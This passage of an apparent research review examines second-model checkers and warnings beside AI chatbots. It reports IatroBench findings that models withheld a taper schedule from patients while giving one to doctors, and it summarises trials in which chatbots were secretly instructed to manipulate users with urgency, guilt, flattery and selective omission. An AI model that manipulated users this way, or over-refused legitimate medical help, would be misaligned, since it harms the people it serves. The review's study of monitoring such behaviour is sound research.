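Similar safety training can make two models withhold the same thing even when both know it. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested models on 60 medical scenarios, and in most of them caution conflicted with what the person needed. In one, someone who takes the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. They ask for a schedule to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five of its answers, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times. All five models that Gringras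 could compare left out more when answering patients than when answering doctors.

A companion with similar training might see nothing wrong with the refusal. But the benchmark can't show how common this is, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models. The two versions of each question also differed in more than who was asking. And caution had some basis here, since ten days is too short for a safe full reduction, according to the benchmark's reference answer.

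Two checkers can also miss the same thing because they define an omission the same way. Gringras had one AI judge score the answers with a detailed protocol and another with a simpler rubric. In 477 of the 551 answers where the first judge found harm from an omission, the second found none. Gringras traced this to the rubric, which allows only a low harm score for a refusal that refers the user to help they can act on. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Replacing the second judge with another model would not have solved the problem, because the new model would have used the same rubric.

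Shared search results are a plausible cause but harder to measure. If both models read the same three web pages about mortgages and none mentions set-up costs, both are likely to miss them. The nearest evidence comes from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), in which several models used the same passages to judge 300 claims. A Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes gave the same wrong verdict less often, on 65 of the 88 claims they both got wrong.

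The larger Qwen model and the Gemma model answered alike partly because both tended to withhold a verdict. One claim was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passages described the crime and the eight-month sentences but did not name the men. Both models answered that there was not enough information, while the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. Pavlíček and colleagues did not give the models different passages for comparison, so their study cannot show how much of the overlap came from the shared evidence.

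### Models' preference for their own answers

A model reviewing an answer may also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

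In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured how much more often an answer was right if a verifier had accepted it. Checking helped most when the verifier came from another model family and least when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had written. The largest gains were in mathematics and logic, where a verifier can work through the steps again. A verifier can't check for most omissions in everyday advice this way.

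In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) studied a problem closer to the ibuprofen case. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, then tested whether four models noticed that they lacked information. The same four models judged the answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, Afrasyab found that judges gave somewhat better marks to answers from their own company's model, enough to change which model seemed safest.

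All four judges were also more lenient than one of the two independent clinicians. On a sample of 50 answers, that clinician thought 52% dealt properly with the missing information, while the judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. But the other clinician's figure was 70%, so the human standard was uncertain. Many of the deletions also cut a message off mid-word, which may have made it obvious that something was missing.

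### What reduces shared misses

Using another company's model is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Song's study, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. Pavlíček and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced the model auditing the evidence with one from another family. On claims the original Qwen judge had got wrong, the new auditor approved wrong verdicts in 32 of 59 cases and the old one in 24 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

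A companion from another company can also introduce its own errors. About 9% of the false positives from Song's outside reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer reported that a real feature or tool did not exist.

Developers could instead choose a companion by measuring how differently it behaves. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a compression program could shrink pairs of their responses. Two responses that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. They removed the part of this similarity that came from length and character frequency.

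Models that differed more on the compression measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten test collections. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. Once the researchers accounted for the compression measure, differences in what the responses meant did not predict fewer shared errors. The method needs no answer key, which would suit open questions, but Tieman and Markou tested votes on questions with known answers, not a single companion looking for omissions.

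Giving the companion a different source of information may help more than changing the model. The largest measured gain came from lists that people wrote. In Zhang and colleagues' study, these lists helped Gemini 3 Flash far more than its own criteria did. But a live checker would have to adapt existing lists, and any mistake in a shared list affects every model that uses it.

Retrieval is most likely to help if the companion runs its own search, since rereading the assistant's source can't reveal a fact missing from that source. A specialist database would help more, since a drug-interaction database would list ibuprofen with warfarin even if neither model mentioned it. None of these studies measured how many shared omissions a separate search or a database would catch. A developer could find out by asking experts to mark what is missing from the primary assistant's real answers, then counting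 how many of those gaps the companion finds with and without the extra source.

Even the database can check only the drugs it is given. If the person with the sore back has not mentioned warfarin, neither model has that information, and a third model would not have it either.

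## Trials of live warnings beside a chatbot

A warning is useful only if the user acts on it. In 2026, two research teams tested this by putting a second AI beside a chatbot and recording what people chose. In both trials, the chatbot tried to steer its users. Steering can involve omissions, but also pressure, flattery and false claims, so the trials are better evidence about how people respond to live advice than about omissions.

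### A second model that gives private advice

In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and helped honestly in the other two. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them a private note after each turn. The warden could not block or rewrite anything, and participants could ignore it.

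The warden's instructions were to step in when it saw tactics such as false urgency or guilt, suspicious claims, or growing pressure after the user had resisted, and to stay silent about routine requests and speculative concerns. Each note gave a risk level and a warning of two or three sentences with one concrete action. In an investment task, for example, the warden noted that the broker kept "pushing for the Harbor fund" and advised the participant to stick to their own calculations.

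Participants made the choice the chatbot steered them toward in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% of conversations with one. Some people would presumably have made that choice without steering, so 65.4% overstates the chatbot's influence. The 35-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of the warden's effect.

| Decision | The chatbot's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
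|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three funds | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Pushed some people away from the best fund |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points | People offered narrower access |
| Choosing a strategy to pitch to a board | The bold option, despite data suggesting a worse payoff | 38 points | More people chose the better option |
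| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not statistically significant) | Pushed some people away from the stronger candidate |

Each decision had only about 60 steered conversations, half of them with a warden if the groups were equal in size. The weaker result for hiring could be partly due to chance, although the false alarms suggest that the task really was harder for the warden.

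When the assistant was honest, the warden lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring task, a helpful consultant has to discuss both candidates' weaknesses, and the warden too often treated this as steering. In one note, it warned that the AI was raising doubts about the participant's preferred candidate "to unseat your decision". Helpful and manipulative consultants both raise doubts, so telling them apart depends on whether the doubts are justified, and a model watching for pressure tactics may never check that.

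In the investment task, participants had to maximise their returns, so the honest broker favoured the fund with the highest expected return. Some participants were already inclined to limit their worst possible loss, and the warden strengthened that inclination by describing the broker's emphasis on expected returns as potentially manipulative. Yet when the broker was dishonest, the warden had told a participant to rely on expected value. It seems to have reacted more to the broker's persistence than to the quality of the argument.

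The loss was less clearly harmful when a coding assistant asked for files. Participants with a warden granted fewer justified requests for folder access, but they typically offered to upload the specific file or paste its text instead. Most users would probably accept that inconvenience.

In this trial, the warden prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 steered conversations and caused 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If all the decisions matter equally, it prevents more bad decisions than it causes only when more than about 20% of conversations involve steering (8.6 / (35 + 8.6)). The same base-rate problem makes most flags wrong when few answers have an omission.

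The 8.6-point fall is also uncertain. If people with an honest assistant normally chose well 90% of the time, a trial would need roughly 260 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. This trial had about 120 per group. Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

### Simulated users and weaker wardens

The team also built COAX-Bench, a collection of 14 scenarios in which language models play the user, the chatbot and the warden. The scenarios include the four from the human trial and others such as selling a charity a subscription it doesn't need. Across seven families of models, the manipulative chatbot succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. Adding a warden also reduced good outcomes with an honest assistant by 14.8 points, so on these figures the break-even point would be about 40% of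 conversations rather than 20%.

Even a warden weaker than the chatbot provided most of the benefit. In the main simulations, the chatbot was the strongest of three models in its family and the simulated user was the weakest. A warden no stronger than the simulated user cut the chatbot's success to 13.5%, a middling warden cut it to 12.8%, and one as strong as the chatbot cut it to 10.8%. The strong wardens did significantly better than the weak ones.

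These wardens came from the same families as the chatbots they watched, including in the human trial, where both models were from Google's Gemini family. Similar models miss the same omissions because they share gaps in knowledge, but this probably matters less for steering. A manipulative chatbot already has information about the better option, and its attempts to hide or disparage that option leave traces in the conversation, whereas an assistant that has overlooked warfarin leaves none.

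Wachowiak and colleagues also tested a simulated user without a warden. They told it to watch for urgency, appeals to authority, guilt and flattery, and to ask for evidence or refuse if anything seemed wrong. This sceptical prompt worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. A single warning before the conversation could give a user some of the same protection and would be much cheaper than running a second model throughout.

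Simulated users were poor substitutes for people. They resisted manipulation better overall, and they followed the warden's advice against a manipulative chatbot much more closely than people did. The warden had a similar effect on both groups only in the investment task. The decisions of any single model also varied too little to predict what a diverse group of people would do, and averaging several models helped only partly. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using COAX-Bench to compare warden designs, not to estimate how people will behave.

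### Warnings that only ask a question

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that offered less advice. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a classifier detected one of five "dark patterns", meaning behaviour that steers users, possibly against their interests. The patterns were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user hadn't raised, and harmful suggestions. The warning named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user reconsider, but did not say what to choose.

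The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to use one of the patterns at ten set points, each just before the participant had to make a choice. They compared five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two read a briefing about the patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two received live warnings, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

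| Group | Steered suggestions that participants followed | Manipulative messages that participants flagged themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable live warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, because earlier studies of one-off decisions found that making people stop and think reduced overreliance. Requiring a reply brought no detectable gain here, though it may not have made the warning worse. The averages and spreads of the two groups are compatible with a range from a 20-point advantage for the dismissable warning to a 1-point advantage for the one that required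 a reply.

The trial also does not establish that live warnings work better than briefings, since those groups did not differ significantly. Both briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, but with only 30 people per group this fell just short of statistical significance.

The dismissable warning changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could click a small flag on any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. The groups did not differ significantly in flagging, the trial's main planned outcome, or in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. Judging a companion checker by how many problems its users can later name might therefore underestimate its effect.

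Following a steered suggestion was not always a mistake. The flattery was a compliment followed by a suggestion, which could have been a good one. Participants across the groups followed 77% of these suggestions. The choice of hotel is easier to interpret. The chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Half of the participants with no help chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss live warnings. This was only one of ten choices, made by 60 people, but it is the part of the trial that most resembles an omission.

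### How accurate the warnings were

Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their classifier, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from nine candidates. It agreed with the script on 92% of the 90 messages used to compare the candidates, but on only about 80% of messages during the trial. Some decline was likely, because the best of nine scores on a small test is usually partly due to luck. The script was also an imperfect standard, since GPT-4o did not always produce the pattern it was told to. Two of the researchers coded a sample of messages without seeing the script. Each found a pattern in 88% of the messages meant to contain one and in 2% of those meant to be neutral.

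Each person in the dismissable group saw 28 messages, ten of them scripted to be manipulative. On average, the dog barked at 8.7 of those ten and at 4.1 of the 18 neutral ones. About a third of the warnings were false alarms by the script's standard, but participants still followed fewer steered suggestions.

An everyday assistant would probably use these patterns less often. If 5% of its messages were manipulative, and the detection rate stayed at 87% and the false-alarm rate at 23%, only about one warning in six would be right. The trial can't show how people would respond to warnings that were wrong so often. It also can't show whether false alarms put people off good suggestions, because its measure of compliance counted only steered choices. The warden trial was better in this respect because it included honest assistants.

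### Whether suspicion alone is enough

The warden more than halved the chatbot's success, while AI Watchdog's dismissable warning reduced compliance by a quarter. Whether explaining the problem and recommending an action works better than asking a question is not clear from these results, because the chatbots, tasks and measures all differed and both estimates are imprecise. The rough 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 23 to 47 percentage points for the warden's effect and 8 to 28 for AI Watchdog's.

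Neither trial separated the effect of the warning's content from the effect of the suspicion it created. A participant who reads that a broker is pushing a fund may follow the reasoning in the note or just stop trusting the broker. Wachowiak and colleagues could test this only in simulation, where they replaced the warden's full notes with a bare notice of risk. The chatbot's success was 23 points lower with the full notes than with the bare notice. But simulated users follow a warden's advice so closely that a note suggesting an action may work on them almost like an instruction, and the wording may matter less to real people.

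General suspicion seems to be enough to make people harder to persuade on political issues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their view. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. This was a difference of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations did not change people's views much even without a warning.

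The second experiment also told some participants which side the model would argue. This more specific warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warnings also had no significant effect on people's trust in AI in general. The experiments had far more participants than AI Watchdog, which had 30 per group, and they suggest that its briefings may have had a real effect that it was too small to confirm. However, they measured opinions rather than choices. Because every model in them was trying to persuade, they also can't show whether the warning would have made people dismiss an honest model's good arguments.

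The largest trial gave users much more detailed warnings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a harmful belief, such as one that favoured high-risk financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and named the hidden incentive it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

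People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect. For example, the initial notice might have produced much of it just by making people suspicious.

The tags were also more accurate than a real checker's would be, because the chatbot planned which tactic to use before each reply and the interface took the tag from that plan. The researchers had tried having a language model detect tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with two human annotators barely more often than chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog's coders had agreed much more, probably because its five patterns were more obvious than the 17 tactics here. Warnings that work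 when accurate may work less well, or do more damage, when a fallible model writes them.

An early version of the interface had a permanent panel beside the chat that listed every tactic so far. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel. They found the amount of information overwhelming and preferred a short tag attached to the message they were reading. Users might respond the same way to a companion checker that kept a running list of omissions.

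### From steering to omissions

None of these warning systems would help the person with the sore back. The ibuprofen answer contains no urgency, guilt or flattery, and the warden's instructions would keep it from flagging a routine answer. AI Watchdog has no category for an honest answer that lacks an important fact. The trials therefore don't show how well a companion checker would find omissions.

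The trials' findings about users may not fully carry over either. In most of the steered tasks, people already had the information they needed to choose well. The hiring task included two candidate profiles, the investment task gave the odds and fees for each fund, and the Paris task linked to both hotels' listings. A warning that made people doubt the chatbot could send them back to that information. But someone who becomes suspicious of the ibuprofen answer still doesn't know to ask about blood thinners, so a flag about an omission probably has to name what is missing.

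The replies that people sent in the DISARM trial support this. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from participants who saw the disclosures. About 40% contained no resistance, only 5.5% asked for a balanced or alternative view, and 1.1% asked for sources or proof. The interface didn't suggest any questions, and people can resist a chatbot without arguing with it. Still, a checker that says only "something may be missing" would rely on users to ask for the rest, which few of these participants did.

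Supplying a missing fact could also be easier than countering manipulation. A user can check a named fact with a pharmacist or a lender, but can't easily verify a claim about a chatbot's motives. The user can also accept the flag without distrusting the assistant, since both can be right. In the hiring task, the warden did harm by making an honest consultant look dishonest. A mistaken flag about blood thinners wouldn't cast doubt on the assistant's motives, though it could still frighten someone away from a suitable drug.

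The closest direct test of omission flags is still the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Paid evaluators found more planted flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques, which were mostly about missing coverage. Evaluators with the critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6, so pointing out gaps changed their opinion of the whole text. They edited only about 15% of the critiques they used. However, the evaluators didn't have to make any decision that depended on the summary being complete.

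No published trial appears to have shown people warnings that name the facts missing from a chatbot's answer and then measured their decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether incomplete answers lead to worse plans, but with a simulated reader. A language model playing a non-expert read a situation, a question and an assistant's reply, then stated a plan. A second model judged 20% of plans harmful or uninformed in the baseline condition, and between 20% and 23% in six other conditions, which included stored preferences for brevity and replies of only a few words. Only one of the increases was statistically significant.

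Omissions may still be harmful, because the simulated reader was itself a capable model, GPT-6 Luna, and could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. It also became less confident after some of the shortest replies, and it nearly always said that it would check before acting. Many people would lack that knowledge and might not check. Simulated users were also unrealistic in COAX-Bench, where they followed a warden too obediently. A trial of omission flags therefore needs human participants.

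Such a trial could show people complete and incomplete answers and randomly assign them to see no flag, a general notice that something may be missing, or a flag that names the gap. Comparing the two kinds of flag would show whether naming the gap makes a difference. Some complete answers should carry deliberate false alarms, because the harm these do is the main thing that AI Watchdog and DISARM did not measure. If a third of people with an incomplete answer choose badly and a flag reduces this to a quarter, the trial would need about 460 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

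Participants' choices should also have real consequences. Nobody in the AI Watchdog trial had to stay in the hotel they picked or pay for it, and the funds in the warden trial were simulated. People with their own money or health at stake might read a warning more carefully, or they might check the answer without one, so the warning would help less. Each of these trials also lasted only one session. AI Watchdog's participants saw about 13 warnings in 30 to 40 minutes, and nobody knows whether they would still have read them a month later.

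## How flags and silence change users' trust in an answer

Most of the warnings in these trials appeared beside a chatbot that was steering people. In everyday use, a checker would mostly review honest answers, many of them complete, and would sometimes fail to flag a bad one. Its value depends on how users respond in all of these situations, including how much they trust an answer it has not flagged.

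### Four cases

A checker either shows a flag or stays silent, and the answer either lacks something important or doesn't. The table shows the four combinations for the ibuprofen answer.

| Case | What happens | What calibrated trust requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | The user takes warfarin, and the flag mentions blood thinners | Ask a pharmacist before acting, but still believe the stated dose | Overreliance on the answer, if the user ignores the flag |
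| False flag | The flag warns of a drug interaction that doesn't exist | Check the warning, then go back to trusting the answer | Underreliance on the answer |
| Correct silence | The user takes no other medicines, and no flag appears | Trust the answer slightly more than without a checker | Underreliance, if the user keeps waiting for a warning |
| False silence | The user takes warfarin, and no flag appears | Stay almost as careful as without a checker | Overreliance on the answer |

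Users can't tell whether a flag or a silence is correct. The best they can do is weigh a flag by the checker's record, then check the fact it names. Silence gives them nothing to check, so an omission the checker missed is the hardest error to recover from.

A checker's silence can leave someone worse off than having no checker. Suppose a person finds half of all important gaps by reading further, and their checker detects 36.9% of gaps, as the single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes did. If the person acts on every correct flag and reads as carefully as before, they will find about 68% of the gaps. But if silence makes them read less carefully, and they find fewer than about 21% of the gaps the checker missed, they will find fewer than half overall. Research on fact-check labels has found a similar reaction, called the implied truth effect.

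### Trading one error for another

A checker can reduce overreliance and still increase the total number of mistakes. In this invented example, 20 of 100 answers are incomplete, and users respond as follows.

| | Without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers that users accept as they stand (out of 20) | 15 | 9 |
| Complete answers that users reject (out of 80) | 4 | 12 |
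| Total mistakes | 19 | 21 |

Overreliance falls by 30 percentage points, from 75% to 45%, while underreliance rises by 10 points, from 5% to 15%. Total errors still rise because complete answers are four times as common as incomplete ones. With the same changes in behaviour, total errors would stay the same if 25% of answers were incomplete. The checker would also be worth having if accepting an incomplete answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a complete one, because the weighted total would fall from 49 to 39.

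Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, observed a similar trade-off in experiments on second opinions. Online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave its verdict on each review and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the verdict of another worker who had judged the reviews without the AI's help. The researchers chose these second opinions from workers who had agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

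A second opinion that contradicts the AI works somewhat like a flag, so the workers' verdicts imply a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each group.

| Agreement with the AI | Objected when the AI was wrong | Objected when the AI was right | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (77%) | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| Medium (50%) | 53% | 49% | 27% |
| Low (30%) | 73% | 69% | 26% |

Even in the best group, most objections were mistaken. Second opinions from that group lowered overreliance by about 12 points and raised underreliance by about 6. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those changes imply a drop in accuracy of about 1.6 points, though the researchers found no significant change. The same changes would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time, and would lower it by about 4 points if the AI were right 90% of the time. An assistant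 that rarely leaves out anything important therefore needs a checker with very few false alarms.

When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less, whether or not it was right. Agreement did not make them rely on it more, and when the AI was wrong, they relied on it somewhat less even if the second opinion supported it. This is mildly reassuring, because users might take a checker's silence as agreement. However, the participants saw an explicit second verdict on every review and had many chances to notice the two sources disagreeing, so someone whose checker has been silent for a month might respond differently.

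In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from a different AI model. The stated source had no significant overall effect. All the opinions came from workers, so the experiment tested the label and not what happens when a second AI makes its own kinds of mistake. Still, calling a checker "independent" may do little to change how people use it.

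In the third experiment, 336 people worked either with second opinions available on request or with none. Just over a third of those who had the option used it at least once, and underreliance still rose across everyone who had it. But among 31 people who asked for opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence for showing flags only on request, because the comparison was exploratory and the group was small and had chosen to ask.

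### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

A flag that contradicts the assistant without giving a reason leaves users to guess which is right. It could instead explain the checker's reasoning, or show the evidence and let users reach their own conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared these options in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate.

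The team's AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether the fact-checker could still help people with these sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were.

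The researchers compared nine ways of showing the AI's work against giving people no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each condition. The table gives the results for the low-confidence sentences, with exact percentages where the paper states them.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
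| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

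The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only quotations with search results significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People can adopt a verdict with reasons without doing the work themselves, whereas quotations save them the search but still require them to judge for themselves. The interface warned people in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but wrong verdicts with reasons still misled them.

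Evidence may still mislead users. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but the AI may have drawn a wrong conclusion from good quotations. The "wrong" column therefore doesn't show what happens when the quotations are irrelevant or unreliable. A companion checker could easily quote such evidence, for example from a leaflet for the wrong drug.

Showing evidence alone had an advantage only on sentences that were hard for the AI. Some other formats did better on sentences where the AI was more confident, as expected if its verdicts were usually right. The advantage also disappeared as workers gained practice. When the researchers later went back to the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with a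 confidence score made people less accurate. Most people using an assistant at home would not become better fact-checkers as these workers did.

A checker has a harder time separating evidence from a verdict when it flags an omission. If it quotes a leaflet's warning about blood thinners, it already implies that the answer should have mentioned the warning. It can still leave out "This answer is unsafe" and let users decide whether the warning applies to them.

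### Whether other studies agree

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear result with a wider range of questions. The paper's 1,886 questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On some of the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

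People gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. They gained 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the DeepMind study, where wrong verdicts with reasons made people less accurate than they were alone. Here wrong suggestions only failed to help, perhaps because the model's second answer was sometimes right. The comparison covers only 122 questions. One of the lead researchers worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

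The participants' habits are more informative for a checker. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. If users treat flags the same way, the mortgage checker should put the flag about moving house above the one about set-up costs.

The study also tested splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only the ones the model was unsure about. This method failed completely at detecting deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about the suspicious behaviour. A checker that lists the facts an answer needs can fail in the same way, showing its user a careful check of irrelevant facts.

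In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when it is easy to reach. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and certainty score, and could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

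Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They most often said they had used the evidence. About 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations may have saved people time or made them feel that they had read enough.

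In an early version of the task, participants judged the claims themselves, and they often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the task to make people engage with the AI's verdict. For a companion checker, though, it would be a good result if people read the evidence and ignored the AI's opinion.

This supports the DeepMind finding only indirectly. Every group could open the evidence, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. Even with that access, participants missed more than a third of the wrong verdicts. They knew that the evidence was reasonably reliable but not who had published it. Some judged it by whether it contained statistics, which would be a poor guide on the open web.

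### References and highlighting in AI search

Links and coloured highlights are common ways to help people judge an AI answer. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral tested both with 4,927 people in the United States (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, on topics like gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

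Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that was about the same whether all the links were valid or the researchers had replaced one with a broken or irrelevant link. Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad links. Since only one link per answer was bad, the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all useless.

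The highlighting marked statements in green if a search found similar content and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. It lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, and answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the overall fall came from the orange-only version. No group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show whether green would have raised trust. Green could mislead users when an answer omits something, as it would if every sentence of the ibuprofen answer were accurately highlighted in green.

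Li and Aral measured what people thought of the answers, not whether people made better decisions. Lower trust is an improvement only when an answer deserves less trust. The main results also combine ratings of completeness with the other ratings, so it isn't clear whether references made answers seem more complete, the effect that would matter most here.

A newer study, Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), partly supports the result for references. It asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two AI answers and then showed them different kinds of explanation. Naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. The earlier experiment doesn't fully fit this pattern. References raised trust in its answers on police oversight and on jobs replaced by AI, but had no significant effect on the question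 about how often adults need vaccines, one of the most factual of the nine.

Sources can also reduce overreliance. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI that listed sources, although they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had picked good sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. A checker should therefore confirm that a linked page supports its flag, because most users won't check.

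### What this means for the display

These studies suggest four choices for a companion checker, but none of them tested flags about omissions.

| Choice | Tested or inferred | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the missing fact | Inferred | Specific information about where an AI fails has helped people find its errors |
| Show the evidence with the flag | Tested on false statements | Quotations improved accuracy on hard sentences, until people had practice |
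| Avoid an overall "safe" badge | Inferred | Wrong verdicts misled people when reasons or a confidence score came with them |
| State what the checker did not check | Inferred | General disclaimers have had mixed results, and specific ones look more promising |

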